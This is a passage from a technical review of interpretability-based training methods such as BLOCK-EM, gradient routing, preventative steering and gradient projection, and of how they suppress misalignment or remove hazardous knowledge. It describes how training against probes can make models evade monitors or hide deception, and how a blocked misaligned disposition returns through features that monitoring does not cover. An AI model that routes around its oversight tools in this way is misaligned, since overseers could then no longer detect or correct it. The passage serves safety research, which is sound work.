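The critics doubt that anyone can see enough of what a model is learning to make such choices. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argued that selecting among the parts of an update helps only if developers know all the parts and interpret them correctly. Otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they do not understand. On this view, the risk depends on how much of the mechanism the tool captures. A model can satisfy a probe that detects one sign of deception without really changing, but this is harder with a tool that reads most of the computation behind the deception. Existing tools are far from reading that much. Goodfire concedes that researchers are only beginning to understand circuits, and that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training.

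Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test stays independent. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the examination before release can be slow and thorough. SAEs might serve for training, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, might serve for testing. But Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how networks represent things, so a change that makes one tool inaccurate could do the same to the others. It calls its solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

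*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers may train on a measure of alignment if they keep other measures that are uncorrelated with it. Two measures can be correlated because they have the same blind spots, or because training against one degrades both. Researchers can test for degradation by training against one probe and checking whether another still works, perhaps one that reads a different layer. Shared blind spots are harder to find without an independent way of knowing which models are deceptive.

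### Research and frontier use

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends research on using model internals in training, but doesn't endorse doing so in frontier models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to train on behaviour but not on internals. Internals might be better for some purposes, such as telling whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects not only to training on internals but also to training against detectors of bad outputs, because the latter rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

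A commenter on Nanda's post argued that training on internals leaves a developer with nothing else to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals. Nanda replied that many tools can read internals, and that one may keep working after another fails. This answers the objection only if someone has shown that the remaining tool still works.

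Nanda's remarks on retraining show how the two claims can conflict. A developer could keep a probe fixed during training, or retrain it every 100 steps to keep up with the model. Nanda expects retraining to make the method more effective, but he worries that it would also produce a model whose representations no probe can easily read, so the better training signal might leave the developer with fewer ways to test the model. If the probe stayed fixed, the developer could probably train a new one afterwards. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would do broader damage than a penalty in the loss, which might spoil only the one probe. Nanda said he would prefer experiments to guesses.

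He also doubts that the test the critics want to protect is very useful yet. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments experimental. Reserving the tools for testing gains little if they never become reliable, but a developer that trains on them now may never find out how reliable they could have been.

The sharpest disagreement is over what companies would do with the research. Nanda thinks changing a frontier company's training systems is so much trouble that nobody will do it soon without a large benefit. A commenter estimates that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda concedes that this version would be easier than the others. Another commenter expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it causes concealment. Nanda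 thinks researchers could easily test for this, but that a company might reasonably ignore the result if the interpretability tool that the training broke had never been useful.

### Which methods the objection reaches

This objection applies most clearly to BLOCK-EM, whose loss directly penalises internal features. Low activity in the penalised latents after training shows mainly that the penalty worked, so the developer needs other evidence that the disposition is gone, such as the graded answers that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used. Nanda gives a reason to expect this kind of method to work better than penalising deception in general. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so if a model can do the task well without the bad disposition, the block only has to be harder to evade than the good solution is to learn. Training a model to give bad financial advice may be such a case, since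 it can learn to do this without becoming malicious everywhere.

It is less clear whether concept ablation and preventative steering count as training on what interpretability tools read. Both use a direction extracted from the model's activations, but neither rewards the model for a lower reading along it. The weights still adapt to the vector that preventative steering adds, so a low reading along that vector would be poor evidence of how the model behaves, and a developer would do better to test the model another way. Concept ablation causes a similar problem, because the model learns to work without the deleted direction.

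The objection hardly applies to data filtering, inoculation prompting or gradient routing. In routing, for example, the developer chooses examples by subject, without using an internal detector. The problem could return if the developer used a probe to label the data, or adjusted the masks until a probe no longer detected the unwanted structure. Cloud and colleagues suggest keeping a module and treating strong activity in it as a warning. That warning would lose much of its value if anyone trained the model to suppress the activity.

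## Whether confinement holds when labels are missing and models grow

With complete labels, a developer who only wants to remove a capability has little reason to choose routing over filtering. The case for routing therefore depends on how well absorption keeps the knowledge confined as more labels go missing, and on whether that changes in larger models.

### Hiding labels at random

Cloud and colleagues tested this on their 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. They hid the labels on a random share of the tree stories and treated the unlabelled ones as harmless. Filtering therefore left those stories in the training data, while Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) trained the whole network on them. They measured how far each method raised the loss on tree stories, averaging over at least five runs per setting.

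ERA raised the loss more than filtering did whenever any labels were missing. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for the method, reports increases of about 0.5 for ERA and 0.3 for filtering when half the tree stories had labels, and about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter did. An increase of 0.5 means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 61% of the probability it gave before, and an increase of 0.25 means 78%. ERA's effect fell by about half when the labelled share dropped from a half to a quarter, so absorption was far from complete.

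A commenter on the post argued that companies building frontier models will prefer filtering because they will care most about performance, and ERA became worse at other stories as the researchers routed more data. The commenter also noted that the difference was small, and that routing is feasible more often because labelling some of the data is much easier than labelling all of it.

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test on their 64-million-parameter bilingual model. They trained it on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories in Spanish, then removed Spanish from it. They moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, again at random. Before comparing the models, they adjusted each one's overall probability for every token so that a few extremely low probabilities could not make the removal look more effective than it was.

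Filtering was much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Missing 1% leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens in the training data, which is probably enough to learn many of the common words in children's stories. Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing, removed more Spanish than filtering at every error rate above zero. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained without any Spanish. However, its English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. At every error rate, it removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the original version of gradient routing.

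A real classifier also flags harmless text. Filtering discards that text, while masking uses it to train parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues simulated many combinations of the two kinds of error. Masking removed more of the model's knowledge of Spanish in most of them, especially when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish text. Filtering matched it only when the classifier caught all the Spanish text. Models trained with masking were worse at English across most of the range, though the gap narrowed as the classifier became less accurate.

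These simulations do not test what happens when the classifier confidently labels a dangerous document harmless. Selective Gradient Masking switches off the reserved parameters while the model trains on text confidently labeled harmless, and in the simulations that text was all English. The reserved parameters could not learn from a dangerous document mixed in with that text, so the rest of the network would have to. Routing therefore works better when the classifier is unsure about a dangerous document than when it is confidently wrong.

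### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues measure how much knowledge escapes confinement with a quantity they call leakage:

leakage = T_equivalent / T_unlabelled

T_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the training data. T_equivalent is the number of forget tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to match the routed model's loss on forget data after deletion. The researchers found T_equivalent by training a series of ordinary models on all the English text and increasing amounts of Spanish, and recording each model's loss on Spanish.

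When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from the documents the filter missed just as it learns from any others.

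In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was consistently lower in larger models across the range tested, which started at 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that filters would have to become more accurate for larger models, whereas routing might tolerate more labelling errors.

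That research can also count against routing, because leakage is measured as a proportion and the danger may depend on the absolute amount. If a classifier misses 100 million tokens of virology and leakage is 0.7%, the rest of the network still learns as much as it would from 700,000 tokens. Frontier models also train on far more data, so the classifier could miss more dangerous text, and the models may learn more from each document.

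The trend can't be attributed to the number of parameters alone, because Shilov and colleagues increased the training data along with it. To simplify the comparison across sizes, they also skipped the adjustment of token probabilities. Deleting parameters can leave a model with extremely low probabilities for some tokens, which raises its loss without necessarily reflecting lost knowledge. The ordinary models had no parameters deleted, so skipping the adjustment could make leakage look lower than it was.

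On unlabelled text, the gradient passes back through the designated parameters into earlier layers, and one commenter on the forum post worried that those layers might learn the same material. The commenter estimated about a 63% chance that the network would still learn the bad behaviour to a significant degree, before realising that the post described completed experiments. The leakage figures count whatever the model learns outside the designated parameters, including in earlier layers, so little seems to have leaked this way at 64 million parameters.

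### How far absorption explains the results

Low leakage fits the absorption hypothesis but could have other causes. The most direct evidence for absorption is the gradient measurement on the bilingual model, in which Spanish stories mainly changed the designated parameters. Update size cannot be the whole explanation, because the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, yet the leakage figures show that they learned very little Spanish from the unlabelled stories. Perhaps Spanish stories mainly improve how these other parameters handle plots, which are the same in both languages. The measurement was also made after training, when the designated parameters already encoded Spanish. Early in training, they encode little that could reduce the error on an unlabelled story, so there is less reason to expect absorption.

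Roland and colleagues' work on GRAM provides less direct evidence. One setting in GRAM controls how often the core learns from labelled text on the modules' topics. In the 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, when the core never learned from this text, removing a module left a compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed topics (the equivalent of 69% of an ordinary model's training). When the core always learned from it, the ratio was 0.89. Filtering scored 0.78 in a similar comparison. An active module therefore seems to have kept some of the knowledge out of the core even when the core's updates were never blocked, but most of the confinement depended on blocking them at least some of the time.

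### Errors from a real classifier

Real classifiers do not make mistakes at random, though hiding labels at random is convenient for an experiment. For their Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues used the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no errors. They trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens, about 3.7% of which came from articles labelled as biology. Each article received only one label, so an article about a disease or a national park could contain a lot of biology but be labelled as something else.

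Masking left the model slightly worse at biology than either filter did. The higher loss was spread across many biology tokens rather than concentrated in a few. When the researchers repeated the experiment with military articles as the forget set, masking again removed more of the topic at any given level of general performance.

To express these losses as amounts of compute, Shilov and colleagues trained four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted the curve

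ℓ = α · C^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each group of topics. The curve converts any loss into the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. The 99% reduction for masking on biology, against 95–96% for the filters, is an extrapolation, because even the smallest of the four models used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute.

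The same calculation gives the loss in general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues report that masking loses the equivalent of 5% of training compute in some places and 6% in others. Both figures compare masking with ordinary training, but a developer who wants to remove biology would be choosing between masking and filtering. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the ordinary one because they spent the same compute on fewer topics. The improvement was equivalent to 10% more compute for the narrow filter, which removed only biology, and 15% more for the broad one. Using the 5% figure, we can estimate that the masked model had the equivalent of about 14% less compute than the narrowly filtered one (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86).

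Cloud and colleagues tried much narrower labels in a 700-million-parameter model. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and tested the model on text about hazardous biology. Deleting the designated neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on hazardous-biology text (by 1.69). After a short repair by training on general text and a brief retraining on two hazardous-biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, but only 0.03 above it on general text. The hazardous-biology increase was still 0.17 when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so routing had affected more than those tokens.

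This evidence is useful because the missing labels were not a random sample. But the experiment did not include a filtered model, so it cannot show that routing beats filtering when labels are this narrow. The commenter who pointed out the loss in performance judged the result well behind what the Deep Ignorance project achieved by filtering, though the two projects used different models and measures.

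### Half the labels missing in GRAM

Roland and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison with filtering when labels are missing. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text and the same four specialised domains as in their test with full labels, but removed the labels from half of the data. On unlabelled batches, GRAM used the core and all four modules together to make predictions, and updated all of them. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled batches as general text.

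After the researchers deleted every module, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the four domains. Filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85, so they removed much less. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 versus 0.99 for filtering. These are averages over three runs, and the differences on the four domains are far larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.01.

GRAM needed a different architecture to achieve this. In the experiments with full labels, each module was about 10% as large as an ordinary MLP layer. With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module to 1.25% and the core to 95%. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, however, warns against making a region too small for the dangerous knowledge, because the model would then have to store some of it elsewhere. The right size is evidently hard to predict, and a developer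 can afford few trial runs with a frontier model.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the general training data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. Data from the four specialised domains always added a combined 1% to the general data. At each size, they kept the virology module, removed the other three, and compared the result with a model trained only on general text and virology.

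GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, and both fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed domains as size increased. Because filtering shows the same trend, the trend is not evidence that routing confines knowledge better in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that most of what a small model learns from a nuclear physics paper is general language, which it can also learn from other text. A larger model learns more of the physics, so it loses more when the developer removes the physics papers or the module trained on them.

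The compute ratio can make this trend look more reassuring than it is, because it compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. As an invented example, suppose a small ordinary model reaches a loss of 3.2 on nuclear physics after 60% of its training, and a larger one reaches 2.8 after 30%. If the small and large GRAM models have losses of 3.2 and 2.8 without their physics modules, their ratios are 0.6 and 0.3. The lower ratio suggests that removal works much better in the larger model, but that model still predicts nuclear physics text better than the small one does.

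Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their July 2026 summary that bigger models remain better at the forgotten topics in absolute terms. Someone trying to misuse a model cares about what it can do, not how it compares with a version the company never released. This problem affects filtering as well, so it does not favour either method, but it means the falling ratios cannot show that a larger model with its module removed is safe.

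Results from the largest models also warrant caution. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and at 5 billion GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the domain it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. In the smaller GRAM models, updates from general text had diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers had compensated by showing the specialised data three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the dilution but did not reduce the repetition. A single comparison at 200 million parameters supports their explanation. The same fix raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio on removed domains, which went from 0.70 to 0.69, so the anomaly probably does not affect the results on removal.

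Adding topics did less harm than one might expect when Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate modules in the children's-story model from 4 to 20. The ratio on removed topics rose modestly but stayed between about 0.65 and 0.74, compared with about 0.9 on retained topics.

### What a frontier developer could infer

All the GRAM models in the scaling experiment were trained with complete labels, and the GRAM test with missing labels used one model size and a different architecture. Only the leakage measurements vary both model size and missing labels, and they stop at 64 million parameters. The good results with complete labels at up to 5 billion parameters therefore do not show that a model of that size would absorb unlabelled documents.

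Spanish is also easy to confine. Nearly every Spanish sentence contains words that identify the language, and Spanish made up about 60% of the training tokens in the bilingual experiment. Dangerous virology is much rarer and shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their biology set, at about 4% of the tokens, was probably larger than a realistic one. The GRAM experiments were closer to realistic proportions, with each domain at about 0.25% of the data, but they removed whole fields rather than only the parts useful for weapons.

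None of these comparisons measured whether a model could help someone do harm, and none of the routed language models had been trained to follow instructions. Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small for tests of hazardous knowledge to be meaningful, so they relied on loss. A higher average loss on virology papers makes it likely that a model knows less virology, but it could still know the few facts that matter most. O'Brien and colleagues did test their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on hazardous knowledge, and the models did about as well as guessing even though the filters were imperfect. Missing labels may therefore harm filtering less than the Spanish experiment suggests, at least for specialised knowledge and models of that size.

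The pattern of label errors is probably the biggest uncertainty. When researchers hide labels at random, the unlabelled documents resemble the labelled ones, so the designated parameters are likely to respond to them. A real classifier tends to miss documents unlike its training examples, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday language or buried in a long document about something else. The designated parameters learned from the documents the classifier caught, so they may respond weakly to the ones it missed. Routing would then fail on many of the documents that filtering misses.

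The Wikipedia and virology-token experiments suggest that absorption can extend beyond random errors, but neither measured leakage on the documents that a classifier found hardest. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as a subject for further research. More independent evidence would also help, since Alex Cloud is an author of all three routing studies. Shilov and colleagues cite one result from another group, Schoepf and colleagues, who moved unwanted knowledge into new neurons after training. Their method still worked when they had identified only half of the harmful examples.

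## Whether a blocked function returns by another route during training

A penalty on a representation only raises the loss for one way of performing an unwanted function. Performing it still reduces error on the training data, so the function may return through features or layers that the penalty does not cover. Gradient routing instead lets the network learn the unwanted capability in parameters that the developer later deletes.

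### A model with two routes

A small calculation shows what to expect. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Suppose that the training data are best predicted when some function has a total strength of 1, and that two routes can supply it. Route a is fast. Route b is slow, because each unit of b adds only a small amount, ε, to the total. The developer has found a and penalises it, but does not know about b:

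L = (1 − a − εb)² + λa²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and λ is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, both derivatives must be zero:

∂L/∂b = −2ε(1 − a − εb) = 0

∂L/∂a = −2(1 − a − εb) + 2λa = 0

The first equation requires a + εb = 1. The second then reduces to 2λa = 0, so a = 0 and εb = 1 for every λ above zero. The function returns in full through the other route, and the penalty ends at zero because the penalised route is unused.

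The penalty does change how long this takes. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two routes grow at the rates

da/dt = 2(1 − a − εb) − 2λa

db/dt = 2ε(1 − a − εb)

Suppose both start at zero and ε = 0.1. Without a penalty, nearly all the growth happens in a, and the gap between the function's strength and 1 has a time constant of about 0.5 (the time it takes to shrink to 37% of its size). With a very large λ, a stays close to zero and only b can close the gap, at a rate of 2ε² = 0.02, so the time constant is 50.

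At time 5, the unpenalised function is complete, while the penalised one has reached about 10% of its full strength. A developer who tested the network then would reasonably conclude that the penalty works. The penalised function reaches 63% by time 50 and 95% by time 150.

Raising λ further does not lengthen the delay. The time constant for the slow route is approximately (1 + λ)/(2ε²λ), which approaches 50 as λ grows. A weak penalty gives a larger value, but only because a still supplies much of the function in the meantime. The delay depends mainly on how slow the other route is, so halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the delay.

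The result also depends on b being unpenalized. If the developer finds b and adds a second penalty, μb², the function returns only in part. With μ = 0.01 and a very large λ, b settles at 5 and the function returns at half strength. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all parameters towards zero, could have a similar effect. If ε is zero, there is no other route and the function stays blocked.

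### BLOCK-EM after more than one epoch

The results for BLOCK-EM, which penalises 20 SAE latents linked to emergent misalignment, come from one epoch of training and could be too early to show whether the misalignment returns. To check, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama model for more epochs on the same incorrect financial advice. They kept the learning rate constant at half its usual starting value, so that the first epoch would change the weights about as much as before.

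Misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. The checkpoint studied most closely had trained for two epochs with λ at 3,000, and about 32% of its answers to the held-out general prompts were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout the run. The 20 latents had not become active again in the misaligned direction, just as route a is idle at the minimum of the two-route model. Monitoring only those latents would not have revealed the problem.

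Training apparently rebuilt the misalignment because becoming broadly malicious still slightly improved the model's predictions. The model had learned to give bad financial advice without the misalignment, but in the one-epoch runs, its loss on that advice ended slightly higher under a strong penalty than without one. Further epochs gave gradient descent time to make this improvement.

### Where the misalignment came back

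Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true. The features may have drifted, so that the penalised latents no longer represent what they did. Later layers may have learned to work around the block. Or the model may carry the misalignment through directions at the blocked layer that the 20 latents do not cover.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) stays fixed while the model changes, so a latent that once stood for a malicious character could come to stand for something else, and penalising it would then be pointless. The researchers checked for this by measuring how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activations at layer 20, and reconstruction stayed good throughout. They also cite earlier work in which most SAE latents kept their function after a base model was instruction-tuned.

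This is fairly weak evidence, because reconstruction quality is an average over everything the layer represents, and a handful of latents could change their role without affecting it much. Steering the re-emerged model along the original 20 latents would be a more informative test of whether they still control its misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu give only the steering scores from when those latents were originally selected. They describe the reconstruction test as a sanity check and conclude that drift is unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't rule it out.

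The evidence against a bypass by later layers is stronger. The researchers froze layers 21 to 32, which the penalty's gradient does not reach, and repeated the long runs. Misalignment still came back, so changes after layer 20 are not necessary for its return.

They then used activation patching. Each time the re-emerged model produced a token, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model on the same text. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights. None of the answers were misaligned or incoherent, and the model refused only 2% of the prompts. Even after two epochs of training, the later layers did not produce misalignment when they received the original model's activations.

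In another patching test, the researchers replaced only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the block reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or any later layer. They treat this as weak evidence that the early layers prepare the misaligned behaviour while the model processes the prompt.

Both results place the cause at or before layer 20, but neither identifies the directions involved, because each patch replaces a layer's entire state. To find these directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for latents, this time comparing the original model with the re-emerged one. They found 20 latents at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment. These scored 14 points on average, compared with 24 for the original set.

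The lower score is consistent with a second, less efficient route. However, a latent's score depends partly on how much misalignment it repairs, and the re-emerged model was somewhat less misaligned than the one used for the original search, so there was less to repair.

If the misalignment had moved to latents outside the block, extending the block should reduce it. The researchers combined latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long runs. At every penalty strength they compared, misalignment stayed lower across the epochs than with the original 20 latents. They describe this as a partial restoration of the effect.

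The new latents may not account for all of the improvement, because the set was also five times as large. In shorter runs comparing 15 sets of latents, set size and penalty strength mattered much more than which search the latents came from. A fair test would compare the combined set with 100 latents from the first search alone. Larger sets also tended to make the model worse at the fine-tuning task, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training.

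Another option is to block the last layer, since no later layer could then bypass the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the full procedure at layer 32 and found it much less effective in both one-epoch and longer runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the autoencoder they used there came from the base version of Llama, not the instruction-tuned one. Still, the result gives no reason to think blocking one well-chosen layer is enough. They suggest blocking several layers at once or adjusting the penalty during training, but leave both to later work.

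### Removing the gradient along a trait

A more direct approach than BLOCK-EM's penalty is to remove the part of the gradient that strengthens a feature. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tried this with an "evil" trait in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data consisted of malicious answers, such as advice to gaslight people.

The researchers took the persona vector for the trait, the direction that separates evil answers from harmless ones. At every layer and every token, they altered the component of the gradient along that direction. In some runs they removed the component, and in others they forced its sign so that it always weakened or always strengthened the trait. After one epoch, another language model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100:

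| Treatment of the gradient along the "evil" direction | After training on evil answers | After training on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The same treatments along a random direction had no effect, so the chosen direction clearly matters. Yet removing the gradient along the chosen direction at every layer made almost no difference to what the model learned. In the two-route model, removing the fast route causes a long delay. There was no visible delay in this experiment by the end of the epoch, which suggests that other routes to the trait were about as fast as the blocked one.

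Alternatively, the model may still have learned the trait along the same direction. Training changes activations only through the weights, and weight updates from other parts of the gradient can still move activations along the persona vector. The block would then have been incomplete, and the function would not have needed another route. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, removing the gradient along a known direction is a poor defence.

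Forcing the gradient to weaken the trait worked because it closes a route and also pushes the activations away from the trait, which can offset whatever the other routes add. But the push does not stop on its own. When Grant and colleagues continued it beyond one epoch, the activations moved very far along the direction and the model's answers became incoherent.

GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, also removes one component from the gradient, but it eliminated the measured misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. It derives that component from the weight changes in an ordinary fine-tuning run, while a persona vector comes from comparing answers. This may explain the different results, since a direction can be good for detecting a trait without being the main one through which training builds it, but the two studies also used different models and data.

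### Does supplying the trait close the other routes?

Preventative steering adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning to reduce the training pressure to encode the trait in the weights. This should keep the trait from returning by another route, because once the vector supplies enough of it, learning it by any route no longer lowers the loss. Grant and colleagues found only partial support for this when they steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at layer 20 and trained it on the evil answers for three epochs.

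The defence depended on adding more of the steering vector than was needed to fit the evil answers, so that training changed the weights to counteract it. The loss on those answers was lowest at a steering strength of about 0.75. If supplying the trait with the vector were enough to prevent the model from learning it, training at around that strength should have taught the weights very little of it. At a strength of 1, the trained model still scored 63.3 for evil, compared with 91.7 without steering. The score fell to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and to 2.8 at 9.

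The models trained at strength 2 give a clearer sign of a second route. Without the steering vector, their activations lay an average of 7.0 further from the trait along the persona vector than the original model's, whereas an undefended model's had moved 5.7 towards it. Despite this low internal reading, the steered model still scored about a third of the maximum for evil. The remaining trait did not seem to depend on stronger activation along the persona vector at layer 20.

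Overshooting also interferes with harmless learning. The researchers wrote the evil answers entirely in capital letters and tested whether a defended model would still learn to use capitals. Without a defence, the model wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. This fell to 51% at a steering strength of 2, and at 3 or more the steering largely blocked the habit. Steering harder would probably close more routes, but it would also stop the model from learning some of what the data was meant to teach.

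Steering looks more stable than a penalty as training continues. The evil score rose early in the three epochs and then levelled off, and by the end the training signal along the vector had almost vanished. With inoculation prompting, the score kept rising gradually. The two-route model predicts this kind of unfinished rise for a slow route, so tests of inoculation should run for longer than the planned training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM outperformed both methods, but they compared one-epoch runs, which end before BLOCK-EM's main weakness appears.

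*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested weight edits in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One set of edits removed or reduced the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The paper's subtitle describes the result of fine-tuning as "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal". If a behaviour recovers while the edit remains in place, it must be using something the edit did not change, a possibility that Barez and colleagues had raised for refusal.

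### Blocking the directions in which the weights move

BLOCK-EM and preventative steering work on a model's activations. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, instead blocked directions in weight space, as GRASP does. The network was a one-layer transformer with 13,472 parameters, small enough that every stage of training is easy to record. Its task was a form of induction. Given a short sequence in which one token appeared twice, it had to predict the token that had followed the first occurrence.

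The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the network for 10,000 steps and record its parameters every 10 steps.
2. Break the recorded changes down into "modes", which are directions along which many weights move together in fixed proportions.
3. Rank the modes by how much they changed the network's output.
4. Restart from the same initial weights and remove the top-ranked modes from every gradient, so that the weights cannot move along them.

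The last step replaces each gradient g with g − UUᵀg, where the columns of U are the blocked modes. Unlike BLOCK-EM's penalty, this completely removes the gradient's component along those modes. The table gives accuracy on sequences not seen in training, averaged over five runs. Guessing among the six possible answers would score about 17%.

| Modes blocked | Accuracy at step 7,000 | Accuracy at step 10,000 |
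|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| The leading one | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| The leading three | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| The leading five | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| Five others with a similar amount of movement | 87.0% | 98.0% |

Blocking the leading modes damaged learning, and none of those runs reached 90%. The damage was not simply due to losing five directions of movement. The control runs in the last row lost five less important directions and were behind at step 7,000, but they had almost caught up by step 10,000, so the network could replace those directions fairly quickly.

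Whether it could also replace the important ones is unknown because the runs stopped at step 10,000, as Honarvar acknowledges. Average accuracy rose by 5 to 14 points over the last 3,000 steps, which could be the start of a slow recovery, but the five runs varied too much to tell. Every unblocked run had passed 90% accuracy by step 7,000, so if the other routes were 100 times slower, as in the two-route model, recovery would take around 700,000 steps.

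The result is still useful because it shows that a hard block can hold for longer than ordinary training takes. But the modes came from a completed run with the same initial weights and training data, so a developer would need to train a model once, identify the modes, and train it again. The top mode might also carry abilities that the developer wants to keep.

### A faster route to a worse result

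The illustration assumes a slow second route, but the oldest experiment of this kind contradicts that assumption. When Chen and colleagues penalised grammatical attention in the 110-million-parameter BERT in 2023, an alternative strategy appeared well before the attention pattern normally forms.

They suggest that the alternative relies on the general meaning of a long stretch of text and makes less use of sentence structure. Their evidence is that the model began to get better at filling in a missing word from a longer context when the alternative set in, and improved on shorter contexts later. A model that mainly registers which words are present could predict a missing word from the topic without working out the grammar.

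This strategy replaced only part of what the penalty had blocked. After 100,000 steps, the penalised model had a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.77 for an ordinary model. It picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that some grammatical abilities depend on the attention pattern, although the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of them.

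A model can therefore develop a substitute for a blocked function without recovering the whole function. Gradient descent reinforces whatever lowers the loss, and the substitute may do that without providing the ability the developer was worried about. If that ability was dangerous, this would be a good outcome. With emergent misalignment, however, the substitute features brought back the bad behaviour.

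A substitute can also persist after the penalty is lifted, since lifting it late did not make BERT's original attention pattern form. The two-route model partly explains this. Once b supplies the whole function, there is no gap left to make a grow, even with λ set to zero. But BERT's loss was still higher than normal, so there was room for improvement, and the original pattern still did not form. Real routes can interfere with one another in ways the model omits by simply adding a and b.

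### When to expect a return

A blocked function is likely to return during training if it lowers the loss, another route to it exists, and training lasts long enough for that route to develop. Developers can check some of these conditions more fully than others.

The easiest thing to check is whether the function would still lower the loss. The developer can train one model with the block and one without it, then compare their losses on the same data, excluding the penalty. If the blocked model fits the data just as well without the bad behaviour, continued training on that data puts little pressure on the model to develop it. If the blocked model's loss is higher, that pressure may remain. Even a small gap can matter, since BLOCK-EM raised the loss only modestly and misalignment still returned. But a gap may also have causes unrelated to the unwanted function, so the comparison is better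 at reassuring the developer than at showing that the function will return.

Showing that no other route exists is much harder. A search such as the one for SAE latents can find more routes, but an empty result might only mean that the tool cannot detect them. Broad dispositions are probably the hardest case, because many features can contribute to them. Larger models may have more routes, but none of the experiments described here measures how the speed of rerouting changes with model size.

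If a model needs only one short round of fine-tuning, delaying the function's return may be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models had learned most of the intended skill before misalignment appeared, so developers can sometimes keep ordinary fine-tuning short. Pretraining is far longer, and a block holding for one epoch on 5,900 examples is little evidence that it would last through trillions of tokens.

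A single low score at the end of training is unreliable in any of these cases. In the two-route model, the function grows almost linearly at first, by about 2% of its full strength per unit of time. A misalignment rate of 3% that has been flat for several checkpoints is more reassuring than a rate of 1% that has doubled since the last checkpoint. To tell the two apart, the developer has to test the model's behaviour repeatedly, using prompts unrelated to the blocked features, and continue at least one trial run well past the point where real training will stop.

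## Whether prevention survives later fine-tuning

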